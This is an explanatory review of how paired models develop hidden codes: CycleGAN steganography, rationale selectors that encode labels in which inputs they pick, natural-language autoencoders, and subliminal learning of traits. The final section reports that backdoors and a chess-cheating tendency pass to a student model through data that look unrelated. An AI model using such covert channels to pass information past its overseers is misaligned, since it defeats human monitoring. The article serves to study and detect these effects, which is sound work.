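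But if coin tosses decide the matches, the player shown will belong to about half of all the concepts. With a million players, Simon's proof implies that some tournaments require at least seven examples under the stronger rule. The superset rule permits the one-example method, even though that method is very close to the original coding trick of using item j to name concept j.

### Other ways to block a code

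Most models of teaching follow the superset rule, but *Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026) mentions recent papers that argue it is unnatural in some applications. Zilles and colleagues had already questioned it for cases where a learner can assume that every example was chosen to help. They proposed instead that teaching must not depend on the numbering of the items or concepts, or on which label counts as positive. The code for A and B violates this requirement. Since x₁ and x₂ each belong to both concepts, swapping them leaves A and B unchanged but reverses the code.

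A method can pass this test and still break the superset rule. Zilles and colleagues consider four concepts: {x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₃} and the empty concept. A teacher has to show a negative x₁ and a positive x₂ to rule out every alternative to {x₂, x₃}. A negative x₁ appears in no other concept's smallest teaching set, so a learner that knows this can recognise {x₂, x₃} from that example alone. By the same reasoning, a positive x₃ is enough for {x₃}. However, the negative x₁ and the positive x₃ each fit both {x₂, x₃} and {x₃}, so a learner that sees the two examples together cannot choose between these concepts, the same problem it had with A and B.

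The next table compares the rules on these cases.

| Rule | A and B, taught by x₁ and x₂ | Ring, taught by first items | {x₂, x₃} and {x₃}, taught by x₁ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target may fit the examples | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Added correct examples must not change the answer | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| As above, and no other teacher could rearrange the meanings | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
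| Numbering and label names must not matter | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The numbering rule blocks the ring because "first" and "second" swap when someone reads the ring in the opposite direction. It allows the last case because the pair needs only a shared general way of reasoning, with no agreement about those concepts. Allowing it may be acceptable when both partners are known in advance. A developer who wants to reuse the data on other models should care more about whether the examples are evidence, since another model may not reason the same way.

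Angluin and Kriķis (1997), in *Teachers, Learners and Black Boxes*, instead gave the teacher and learner incompatible ways of representing the answer. Kriķis (1998) develops this joint work in detail in *Learning from Different Teachers and Imperfect Queries*. The target is a mathematical function, and the teacher and learner each have their own programming system. The learner must find a program that computes the function in its own system, so a coded copy of the teacher's program doesn't help it unless it can simulate the teacher's system.

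The protection limits what a learner can be guaranteed to learn. Kriķis reports that if the learner may use any reasonable system, no learning method can guarantee finding a program even for the function that always returns zero. *Teaching a black-box learner* gives a related result for teachers that don't know which concepts their learner can represent. Such a teacher can do no better than random examples unless it interacts with the learner, which lets it find a nearly optimal set.

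SOAR is at the opposite extreme, with two copies of one model and feedback every round. Using a student from another model family would make a private code harder to share, but the student still wouldn't be incompatible with the teacher in Kriķis's sense, since both models can read English.

All these rules except Angluin and Kriķis's treat the examples as an unordered set, but a student that trains over many rounds sees them in sequence, and their order could also carry a code. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) extended the superset rule to sequences in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*. Once the learner has a single preferred concept, it must keep that concept as long as new examples fit it. A learner that answers A after a positive x₁ and switches to B after a positive x₂ breaks the rule, because x₂ also fits A. Mansouri and colleagues say that collusion in sequential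 teaching is still not well understood.

### Testing a student with added examples

A developer can turn the superset rule into a test by training one copy of the student on the teacher's data and another on the same data plus extra correct examples. If the original data contained good evidence, both copies should reach the same conclusion.

Some extra examples expose a code better than others. When the target is A, a negative x₃ would hide the code, because it is correct and proves A by itself. A positive x₂ is more revealing, because it is also correct for A but the teacher and student use it to mean B. A developer won't know the code, so the best place to look for such examples is the material the teacher wrote for other targets.

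Suppose a student has to learn to round numbers, with halves rounded down in version A and up in version B. Examples such as "3.2 rounds to 3" are correct in both. The developer has the teacher write data for each version, then adds the examples without halves from A's data to B's data. If the student switches from rounding halves up to rounding them down, those examples probably carried a signal beyond their arithmetic. The developer should also test adding B's examples without halves to A's data, because a student that receives conflicting signals may follow the one for B, in which case only the lesson for A will fail.

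Both the extra examples and the teacher's own must be correct. In a system like SOAR, whose answer keys are often wrong, correct additions could contradict the lesson even if there is no code, so the developer should first remove the wrong answers.

A neural student can also fail the test without using a prearranged code. The learner in the theory remembers every example and always gives an answer that fits them all. Balbach and Zeugmann (2009), in *Recent Developments in Algorithmic Teaching*, point out that human learners forget examples, respond to their order and don't always give consistent answers. The same is true of neural networks. They learn approximately, so a student that gives the right answer a probability of 52% may switch to a wrong one after a few more training steps. Training on the added examples can also make it forget part of what it learned from the original ones.

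Even the length of training can cause a failure. If the number of training steps is fixed, as in SOAR, doubling the dataset would halve the practice on each original question. The developer should keep that practice constant, mix the old and new examples, and repeat the test with several students.

Running the same test on data from an untrained teacher also helps. The extra examples might reduce the student's gain from 12 points to 3 with the trained teacher's data, but only from 8 to 6 with the untrained teacher's. If that difference is large compared with the variation between runs, it is a reason to examine the trained teacher's data more closely. If both gains fall by three-quarters, the student is probably just forgetting.

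Passing the test doesn't prove that there is no code. The code for 1,000 unrelated labels would pass because it obeys the superset rule. Testing a student outside the pair would expose the code. That student would learn 500 labels from the examples and guess the other 500, so it would score about 75%, while the teacher's partner would score 100%.

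## Training teacher and student together or in turn

If a teacher and student are both neural networks, and training adjusts both to lower the same loss, they can develop a shared code through ordinary gradient steps without anyone giving them one.

Call the teacher T and the student S. The teacher turns a concept c into an example T(c), and the student turns the example into a guess S(T(c)). Joint training changes both networks to lower

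loss(c, S(T(c)))

Nothing in this formula requires the example to belong to the concept. Let π be any reversible way of swapping examples for one another. If the teacher sends π(T(c)) and the student undoes the swap before reading, its guess is

S(π⁻¹(π(T(c)))) = S(T(c))

so the loss stays the same. With four animals and one picture of each, there are 24 ways to assign a different picture to every animal. All 24 can bring the loss to zero, but only one shows each animal as itself.

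Chance can decide which code the teacher and student end up with. An untrained student might lean slightly towards "dog" when it sees a giraffe. The teacher's update then makes it more likely to show a giraffe for "dog", and the student's update makes it more likely to answer "dog" when it sees a giraffe. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) compares such a pair to an encoder and a decoder, which can settle on any code that works for both.

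### Freezing the student while the teacher learns

Milli and colleagues compared joint training with what they called best-response training, in which the student first learns from random examples of each concept. They then freeze the student's weights and train only the teacher. If the teacher shows this student a giraffe for "dog", the student answers wrongly and can't learn to associate the giraffe with "dog".

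They took the idea from cognitive scientists' models of how people teach, which use two equations:

P_teacher(e | c) ∝ P_student(c | e)^α

P_student(c | e) ∝ P_teacher(e | c) × P(c)

The teacher favours examples e that lead the student to the concept c, and α sets the strength of that preference. The student infers which concepts would have led the teacher to choose the example it sees. Many pairs of strategies satisfy both equations, including the giraffe code, so the result depends on where the reasoning starts. The cognitive scientists started with a teacher that picks at random among examples that fit the concept. Best-response training starts with the same teacher, then updates the student and the teacher once each.

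In one task, the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points. The student practised on ten random points from inside each rectangle, and its loss was the squared error in its final guess of the rectangle's edges. The teacher then had to convey each rectangle with two points, which it could place anywhere. It placed them near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to. Nobody had told the teacher to stay inside the rectangle, but the student had only seen points from inside, so an outside point would have misled the student.

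The jointly trained student also recovered the rectangle from two points, but the researchers saw no clear relation between the points and the rectangle. Two points contain four numbers, as many as are needed to specify the rectangle, so the teacher and student could have used almost any reversible formula to encode it.

Milli and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other kinds of concept. In every task, the trained teacher could show two examples.

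| Concept | Intuitive choice of examples | Best-response teacher | Jointly trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | Opposite corners | Closer to the corners than random points | No clear strategy |
| Lines whose lengths cluster around two values | One line at each value | Closer to the two values than random lines | No clear strategy |
| Images defined by size, colour, shape or border | Two images that share only the required properties | 87% of pairs | 0% of pairs |
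| A category in a hierarchy, such as apes | Two images whose closest common category is the target | 100% of pairs | At most 20% of pairs |

To teach "red", for example, the best-response teacher showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. To teach "ape", it could show an orangutan and a siamang, a kind of gibbon. Random examples did better than the jointly trained teacher in both tasks, and matched the intuitive choice 36% of the time in the image task. Joint training therefore produced examples less informative to an outsider than random ones.

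The researchers also tested the best-response teacher on people. Sixty online participants learned about clusters of line lengths, half from the teacher's examples and half from random ones. They then judged five new lines and got credit for a concept only if all five judgments were correct. Average accuracy was 18% with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Many participants seemed to assume that the lengths clustered around one value instead of two, so they accepted lines halfway between the examples. In the image task, 80 participants sorted new images into members and non-members, with 76% accuracy after the teacher's examples and 71% after random ones.

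Both differences were statistically significant, but the second was small. Neither experiment showed people examples from the jointly trained teacher. The human results therefore show that best-response training works better than random examples, while the evidence against joint training comes from the comparison of strategies.

A footnote in the paper reports two other experiments, without figures for either. In the first, the researchers trained a student on random examples and then trained both networks jointly. The teacher's examples were no easier to interpret than those from joint training alone, because the student could still move away from what it had learned from the random examples. In the second, they tried further rounds of alternating training, which made the examples no more interpretable than one round did.

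### An aerial photograph hidden in a map

Two networks trained together can also hide a code inside an output that looks right. CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. Two further networks, called discriminators, check that the results look like real maps and photographs. Training also requires that a photograph translated into a map and back should match the original:

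G(F(x)) ≈ x

where x is the photograph, F draws the map and G recreates the photograph. The map plays the part of a lesson here, since it is all that G has to work from.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that the recreated photographs were more accurate than the maps should have allowed. In one case, G reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed the roof as solid grey. A map can't normally specify such details, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. When the researchers increased the contrast in blank-looking parts of the maps, they found a faint pattern.

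They then added random noise to the maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, disrupted the recreated photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the recreated photograph. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did little damage. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the roads and buildings.

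Another experiment showed that the second network, G, had adapted to the code. Chu and colleagues held G fixed and adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map until G turned it into a photograph they had chosen. The altered map looked the same as the original. They needed smaller changes when they tried this later in CycleGAN's training, so G had become more sensitive to faint signals as F learned to produce them.

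### Fixes for the hidden signal

Damaging the signal during training, so that the code stops working, has not always solved the problem. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, studied a system that could add glasses to a photograph of a face and then remove them. Wrinkles and moles vanished when the system added glasses and reappeared when it removed them, so the edited image must have contained these details in some hidden form. The researchers tried blurring, flipping and rotating the edited images during training, but the network still lost the visible details and still found a trivial way to satisfy the reconstruction requirement. They report that another fix, requiring the network to reproduce the original face when no edit is requested, leaves faces unchanged even when the user requests an edit.

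Their solution makes hiding information unnecessary. A separate connection passes fine detail from the original photograph to the last stages of the network, and an extra discriminator checks that the output contains realistic detail. Chu and colleagues had proposed a similar fix, an additional image channel in which CycleGAN could store whatever the map left out. This suits image editing, where the network is allowed to use the original image. It would not help with a teacher that passes on test answers, because the developer doesn't want the student to get those answers by any route.

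*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of removing the hidden signal. Its CycleGAN turned drawn outlines of cell nuclei into artificial microscope images and back again. In an extreme case, the image showed only one nucleus, yet the network that turned images back into drawings recovered almost the whole original. The researchers planned to use the images and recovered drawings to train a separate program to find nuclei, and it would learn badly from drawings that included nuclei not visible in the images.

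One fix removed the highest 50% of spatial frequencies, the finest detail, before the second network received the image. Another passed the image through a denoising network, and the third added random noise. The table shows how well the separate program found nuclei in real images from two collections. The F1 score combines the share of the program's detections that were correct with the share of nuclei it found. A detection counts as correct only if it overlaps a real nucleus by the stated amount.

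| CycleGAN version | DSB, 50% overlap | DSB, 75% overlap | BBBC039, 50% overlap | BBBC039, 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 | 92.1 ± 4 | 77.3 ± 13 |
| Frequency filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 | 94.1 ± 1 | 85.7 ± 9 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 | 90.3 ± 2 | 82.6 ± 10 |
| Added noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 | 79.1 ± 28 | 61.1 ± 52 |

Noise removed the signal but made training unstable, and results varied greatly across three runs. The denoising network left some of the signal in place. The filter scored highest in three of the four columns, but its lead over the denoising network exceeds the spread between runs only for BBBC039 at 50% overlap.

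Filtering probably succeeded here, where blurring had failed on faces, because the outline of a nucleus contains no fine texture, so the second network could recover it without any. Recreating a face requires details such as wrinkles, so training still rewarded hiding them in the image. Even with the filter, the first network didn't always draw the nuclei in the original outlines. Its images only matched the drawings that the second network recovered from them. Breaking a code therefore stops the networks from benefiting from it, but doesn't ensure that the first network does its job.

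### Encoding the answer in a choice of evidence

A teacher can signal the answer through its choice of which genuine evidence to show, and a filter can't remove that kind of code. Researchers found such codes in systems meant to explain a prediction by pointing to the words or pixels behind it. In these systems, a selector network sees the whole input and passes a small part of it to a predictor network, which must name the label from that part alone. The selector is in effect a teacher that can only quote from the input. Both networks are trained to make the predictor accurate.

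*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example of how this can fail. The selector classifies a review as positive or negative, then picks the first word if it is negative and the last if it is positive. The predictor uses only the word's position, so it is always right even though the word itself explains nothing. In the paper's experiments on beer reviews, one selector supported a negative verdict on a murky beer with ". looks", "no" and "no", leaving out "cloudy" and "pretty gross".

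The paper's remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c the third network's loss, the selector pays a penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty disappears only when the leftover words are worse evidence than the selected ones by a margin h. A selector that picks only the first or last word leaves nearly all the evidence behind, so the third network performs well and the selector receives the penalty. With this network, the selected words for the same beer included "cloudy" and "pretty gross". The penalty forces the selector to include the evidence, but the selector could in principle include a code as well.

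*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports that an existing method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy when allowed to select just one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. A single pixel's value cannot distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. A position among 784 pixels can carry about 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

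They also proved that this code is the best solution under the usual objective if the input determines the label, there are no more labels than features, and the penalty grows with each feature the selector picks. The optimal selector then picks at most one feature per input. Better optimisation would therefore make the code more likely.

A selector can mislead even when everything it picks is real evidence. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, patients have chest pain, and the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the more useful test. A selector can show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which test it sees. Troponin then never appears in the explanation, although it mattered for every patient. The teacher that conveyed two labels with one example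 also passed information through its choice of what to show.

Their remedy resembles best-response training. They train an evaluator on random selections, showing or hiding each feature by coin toss. Since the selection doesn't depend on the input, the evaluator can't learn to infer anything from which features are shown and has to use the features themselves. They use such an evaluator to test existing selectors, and use the same principle to train a new selector.

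Random selections avoid a problem with an earlier test called ROAR, which trained a new predictor on the features that the selector had chosen. Jethani and colleagues point out that the new predictor can learn the selector's code, because the selector uses it consistently. A developer who tests a teacher on a new student could make the same mistake. If that student first practises on hundreds of the teacher's lessons, each paired with the right answer, it may learn the code and appear to confirm that the lessons are sound.

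Training the evaluator on random selections has a practical weakness. If a fair coin decides whether to include each of 784 pixels, the evaluator receives about 392 pixels at a time and almost never just one. Its output for a single pixel is therefore an extrapolation far from its training data, and a selector trained against it might learn to exploit such outputs.

### Language models trained in pairs

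Since 2026, researchers have trained pairs of language models in much the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes pairs built at Anthropic, in which both models are trained together. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in its processing. In a natural-language autoencoder, a verbalizer describes another model's activation in English, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, but the reward does not require the English to be true or even readable.

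In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. In later runs, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty for drifting from normal text. After that, the descriptions stayed readable. The model pairs explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variation in the activations at the start, and this rose to 0.6 to 0.8.

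Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the descriptions relied on a code that depended on exact wording or order, these changes should have made the reconstructions much worse. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, and the size of the drop didn't grow during training. The writing did get steadily worse, however, and the researchers expect that enough further training would eventually produce a code.

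Later tests of released autoencoders also found little sign of such a code. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model reword one pair's descriptions. The rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the description of a different activation would have. But a pair without a code can still be unreliable about details. When a description was compared with a copy that contained one false claim, the reconstructor favoured the true version only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 comparisons.

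In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did find codes in a smaller setting where every fact was known. Tiny models read invented stories with fixed slots, such as a name, a place and an object. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her as being at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction was still excellent. Replacing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction noticeably worse, while replacing "Mia", the one correct detail, barely mattered. The reconstruction also depended on "paint", a wrong guess at what Mia would do next. She goes on to juggle, but the activation came from an earlier point in the story, so it couldn't have contained her next activity. The pair was using the sentence to carry other information.

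Codes like this appeared in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto exposed them by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. For the slots that carried codes, the share of words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True words kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't just worse overall.

These pairs were also first trained on correct descriptions. Like the footnote in Milli and colleagues' paper, this suggests that a good start doesn't reliably prevent a code if both models can keep changing. The Anthropic pairs may have avoided a code because they were large models that already understood English and so could communicate easily from the start. The penalty for drifting may have helped too, or the training may have been too short for a code to develop. No experiment separates these explanations.

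Dingeto's fix was to train the model being described so that simple readouts could recover the important facts from its activations. New pairs trained on those activations developed no codes in five runs. The fix helped less on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. The share of the verbalizer's words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, but the reconstruction still depended on many false words.

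In all these systems, the pair's training score didn't reveal the problem. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao trained a similar pair to describe how a small model transforms its input. Joint training raised the explained variation from 0.119 to 0.503, yet only 20 of 100 descriptions passed both of Hao's checks for accuracy. Hao didn't test whether the pair used a code, and the errors may just reflect a small model's limits.

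### What a frozen student costs

Freezing the student stops it from learning a code shared with the teacher, but also from learning to draw the extra inferences that a helpful teacher's examples allow. It also keeps the student a beginner, as in the SOAR runs without promotion, where teachers wrote less useful questions.

The teacher can also learn to exploit the frozen student's habits. Ten random points along a line 11 units long leave an average gap of one unit at each end, so a student that had practiced on such points would place a rectangle's edges slightly beyond the outermost ones. To show that student an 11-by-11 square, the best teacher would put its two points one unit inside opposite corners. A person who took those points for the corners would draw a 9-by-9 square, with about two-thirds of the area. Milli and colleagues' teacher stayed close to the corners, but best-response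 training doesn't guarantee this.

A teacher can game the reward much more effectively when it has precise information about its student. Chu and colleagues held the second translator fixed while they searched for maps that would produce a chosen photograph, and GPT-2 restarted from the same weights in every round of the QR-code experiment. Neither receiver adapted to its sender during the search. Two models with a common origin may also share channels without any joint training.

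Milli and colleagues' student learns by reading examples into its working memory, so its weights can stay frozen. SOAR's student learns by changing its weights, so the equivalent of freezing is to reset it to the same starting point before each lesson. SOAR does this except at its rare promotions, which makes it much closer to best-response training than INFUSER, which keeps updating both models.

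Even a promoted SOAR student is under less pressure to develop a code than the students in these joint experiments were. It is rewarded for answering questions, whereas they were rewarded directly for decoding whatever the teacher sent. A code could still arise if promotion happened to favour students that responded well to the teacher's quirks.

A reasonable compromise is to freeze the student while the teacher trains, then train the student on ordinary material that the teacher didn't write or select, and freeze it again. The student then improves without adapting to the teacher's habits. This isn't possible when the student can learn only from the teacher's questions, as SOAR's developers intended for problems that were otherwise too hard. In that case, the developer should compare the student's gains after each promotion with those of a student that has never seen the teacher's material.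 In Dingeto's experiments, the equivalent gap between the original reconstructor and an independent one was 0.17 to 0.38 on a scale where perfect reconstruction scores 1, and about 0.003 when there was no code.

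## Traits passed through data that look unrelated

Two copies of the same language model can share a hidden channel without training together, unlike the networks that developed private codes. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher instructed to love owls could pass this preference to a student through lists of numbers. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

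### A preference passed through numbers

In the standard experiment, researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal. They do this in its system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. The teacher then continues short lists of random numbers, and software discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction and trains on the remaining replies. The researchers then ask it questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

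Blank, Bhatia and colleagues ran this experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for numbers associated with cats, such as 9 for nine lives. After training on 10,000 replies, students named the cat in 67.7% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the original model. Results varied widely across six runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.0% to 86.4%. As a control, the researchers trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. That student's internal state barely moved in the direction associated with each trait, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the effect.

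A student doesn't always acquire the same trait as its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues also used teachers instructed to hate cats. Students of these teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did make a difference, however, when the experiment used the colour crimson instead of cats.

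*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher that preferred emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, though a random ranking of the 30 traits would have given 97%. The gains were concentrated among related traits, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's exact preference could miss a similar one in the student.

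The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students to prefer wolves using Qwen's default system prompt. One version of the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt but only 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, although other researchers later got preference rates of almost 100% with the 8-billion-weight version.

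Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to low-rank adapters, a common way to train a model by learning a small correction to its weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that adapters make the effect much easier to produce but aren't necessary. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights could change. Students trained the second way also acquired the preference when given far more data.

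### The theorem, in one gradient step

Cloud and colleagues proved that imitation pulls a student towards its teacher if both started from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, break the argument into steps. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

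δ = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If Δ came from one small training step on some task, the student's step also improves its performance on that task, or at least doesn't worsen it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Training raises the teacher's a by 1, so a + b rises by 1. A student that imitates the numbers can match them in one gradient step by raising a and b by 0.5 each, which gives it half of the teacher's increase in preference for owls. If the student's numbers depended on b − a instead, the same imitation would lower its preference for owls by 0.5. In a neural network, the starting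 weights largely determine how the preference and the numbers are connected, so the guarantee requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that its training objective did not include. The student learned to copy only the spare outputs, using images of random noise. Its training included no digits or labels, yet it classified more than half of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

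The theorem allows the pull to be zero, and it covers only small changes. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that students learned less once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point. They also trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then had students copy only the teachers' digit outputs. Students with a narrow, simple network confused the two about 41% as often as their teachers, while students with convolutional networks hardly ever did. Training a language model takes many steps, so the theorem makes transfer plausible but doesn't predict its size.

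### How similar the two models must be

Blank and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a different model, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often each student named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Qwen before training | Qwen taught by OLMo | OLMo before training | OLMo taught by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
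| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

They concluded that the preference did not transfer in either direction. It didn't transfer within the Qwen2.5 family either. When they trained four models of other sizes on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers, the rate for cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reported the opposite. The researchers used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers had released versions with different starting weights, training texts or text order. Some Pythia versions that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so the researchers retrained two of them. They tried many training settings and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave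 the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among only those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
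| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and texts | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the last row is unlikely to be due to chance. It represents 774 students, and randomly swapping the labels of treated and control students produced more than 229 only 5% of the time. But most students in the cross-model rows did not beat every control, and those that did usually had small gains. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

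The two sets of results are compatible. Blank and colleagues used one training recipe and compared students with the original model. Four of their six cross-model students fell below that baseline, so training on another model's numbers may itself lower these rates and hide a small gain. Tang and colleagues used controls that account for this, and they measured probabilities directly, while Blank and colleagues counted answers. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer through sampled text therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one. None of these researchers tested Tang and colleagues' range of settings on larger instruction-tuned models from different families.

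The kind of text matters too. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work in which preferences passed from one model family to another through a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. Later researchers found subtle traces of those preferences in the answers, which people and language models could often spot. Number lists leave much less room for such clues.

Model family matters less when the student trains on the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its text. In this version of Tang and colleagues' experiment, the student continues ordinary passages and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher built from the student's own model. A test with matching models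 therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much of a trait can pass to the student.

Transfer through probabilities is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities include those for the word "bear". Tang and colleagues also trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point. When they removed animal names from these tokens, transfer fell sharply between copies of the same model and almost disappeared when the teacher was a smaller Pythia model and the student a larger one. Much of the transfer therefore came from the probabilities of animal names, which a filter on the text would not check.

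### What carries the preference

A student can learn a teacher's love of cats from numbers only if those numbers differ from the ones the model would usually write. An early theory was that some words and numbers are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect still occurred without entangled tokens. Most of it disappeared when they excluded divergence tokens from the student's training. These are the rare points where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

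In some models, how often the teacher writes each number is enough to produce much of the trait's transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. The random lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. In larger instruction-tuned models, earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect, so order probably matters more in those models.

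Blank and colleagues looked at the models' internal states instead. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal state, pushes its behaviour in a certain direction. They calculated one for the teacher by averaging the difference that its instruction made:

v = average of (state with the cat instruction − state with a neutral instruction)

The student's internal state moved in nearly the same direction during training. Students acquired almost none of the preference when v was removed from the teacher while it wrote the numbers. They acquired the preference again when v was used in place of the instruction. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect on the original model's answers also failed to transfer. This theory explains why the model matters. The vector affects talk about cats in an understandable way, but its effect on numbers depends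 on arbitrary details of that model's weights.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested the role of such accidents by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. It should have weakened the effect if the numbers carried meaningful associations with animals.

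Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors, however. In their experiments, students imitated a steering vector only if the researchers had used one, rather than an instruction, to create the teacher's preference. Part of the disagreement may come from how each group calculated its vectors. Hadley and Gultepe used requests to describe an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the teacher's state just before it wrote numbers. But this difference wouldn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the numbers from an instructed teacher.

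### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line instruction is enough to make a model fond of cats. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether data that look unrelated could pass on traits that are harder to put into words. In the main experiments, teacher and student were versions of the same Qwen model.

One teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, which no model could have encountered before. Another learned to count letters. A third acquired a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The researchers also used a steering vector to make a fourth teacher cheat at a chess task that it could win only by cheating. They filtered out related material, then trained students on word lists, number lists or answers to unrelated instructions.

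| What the teacher did | Student trained on | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the random network (share of variance explained) | Token probabilities | 0.27 (best linear formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Predicted the random network | Sampled text | 0.27 (best linear formula) | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Counted letters correctly | Sampled text | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
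| Answered in French after a female name | Token probabilities | 0.0% (after a male name) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
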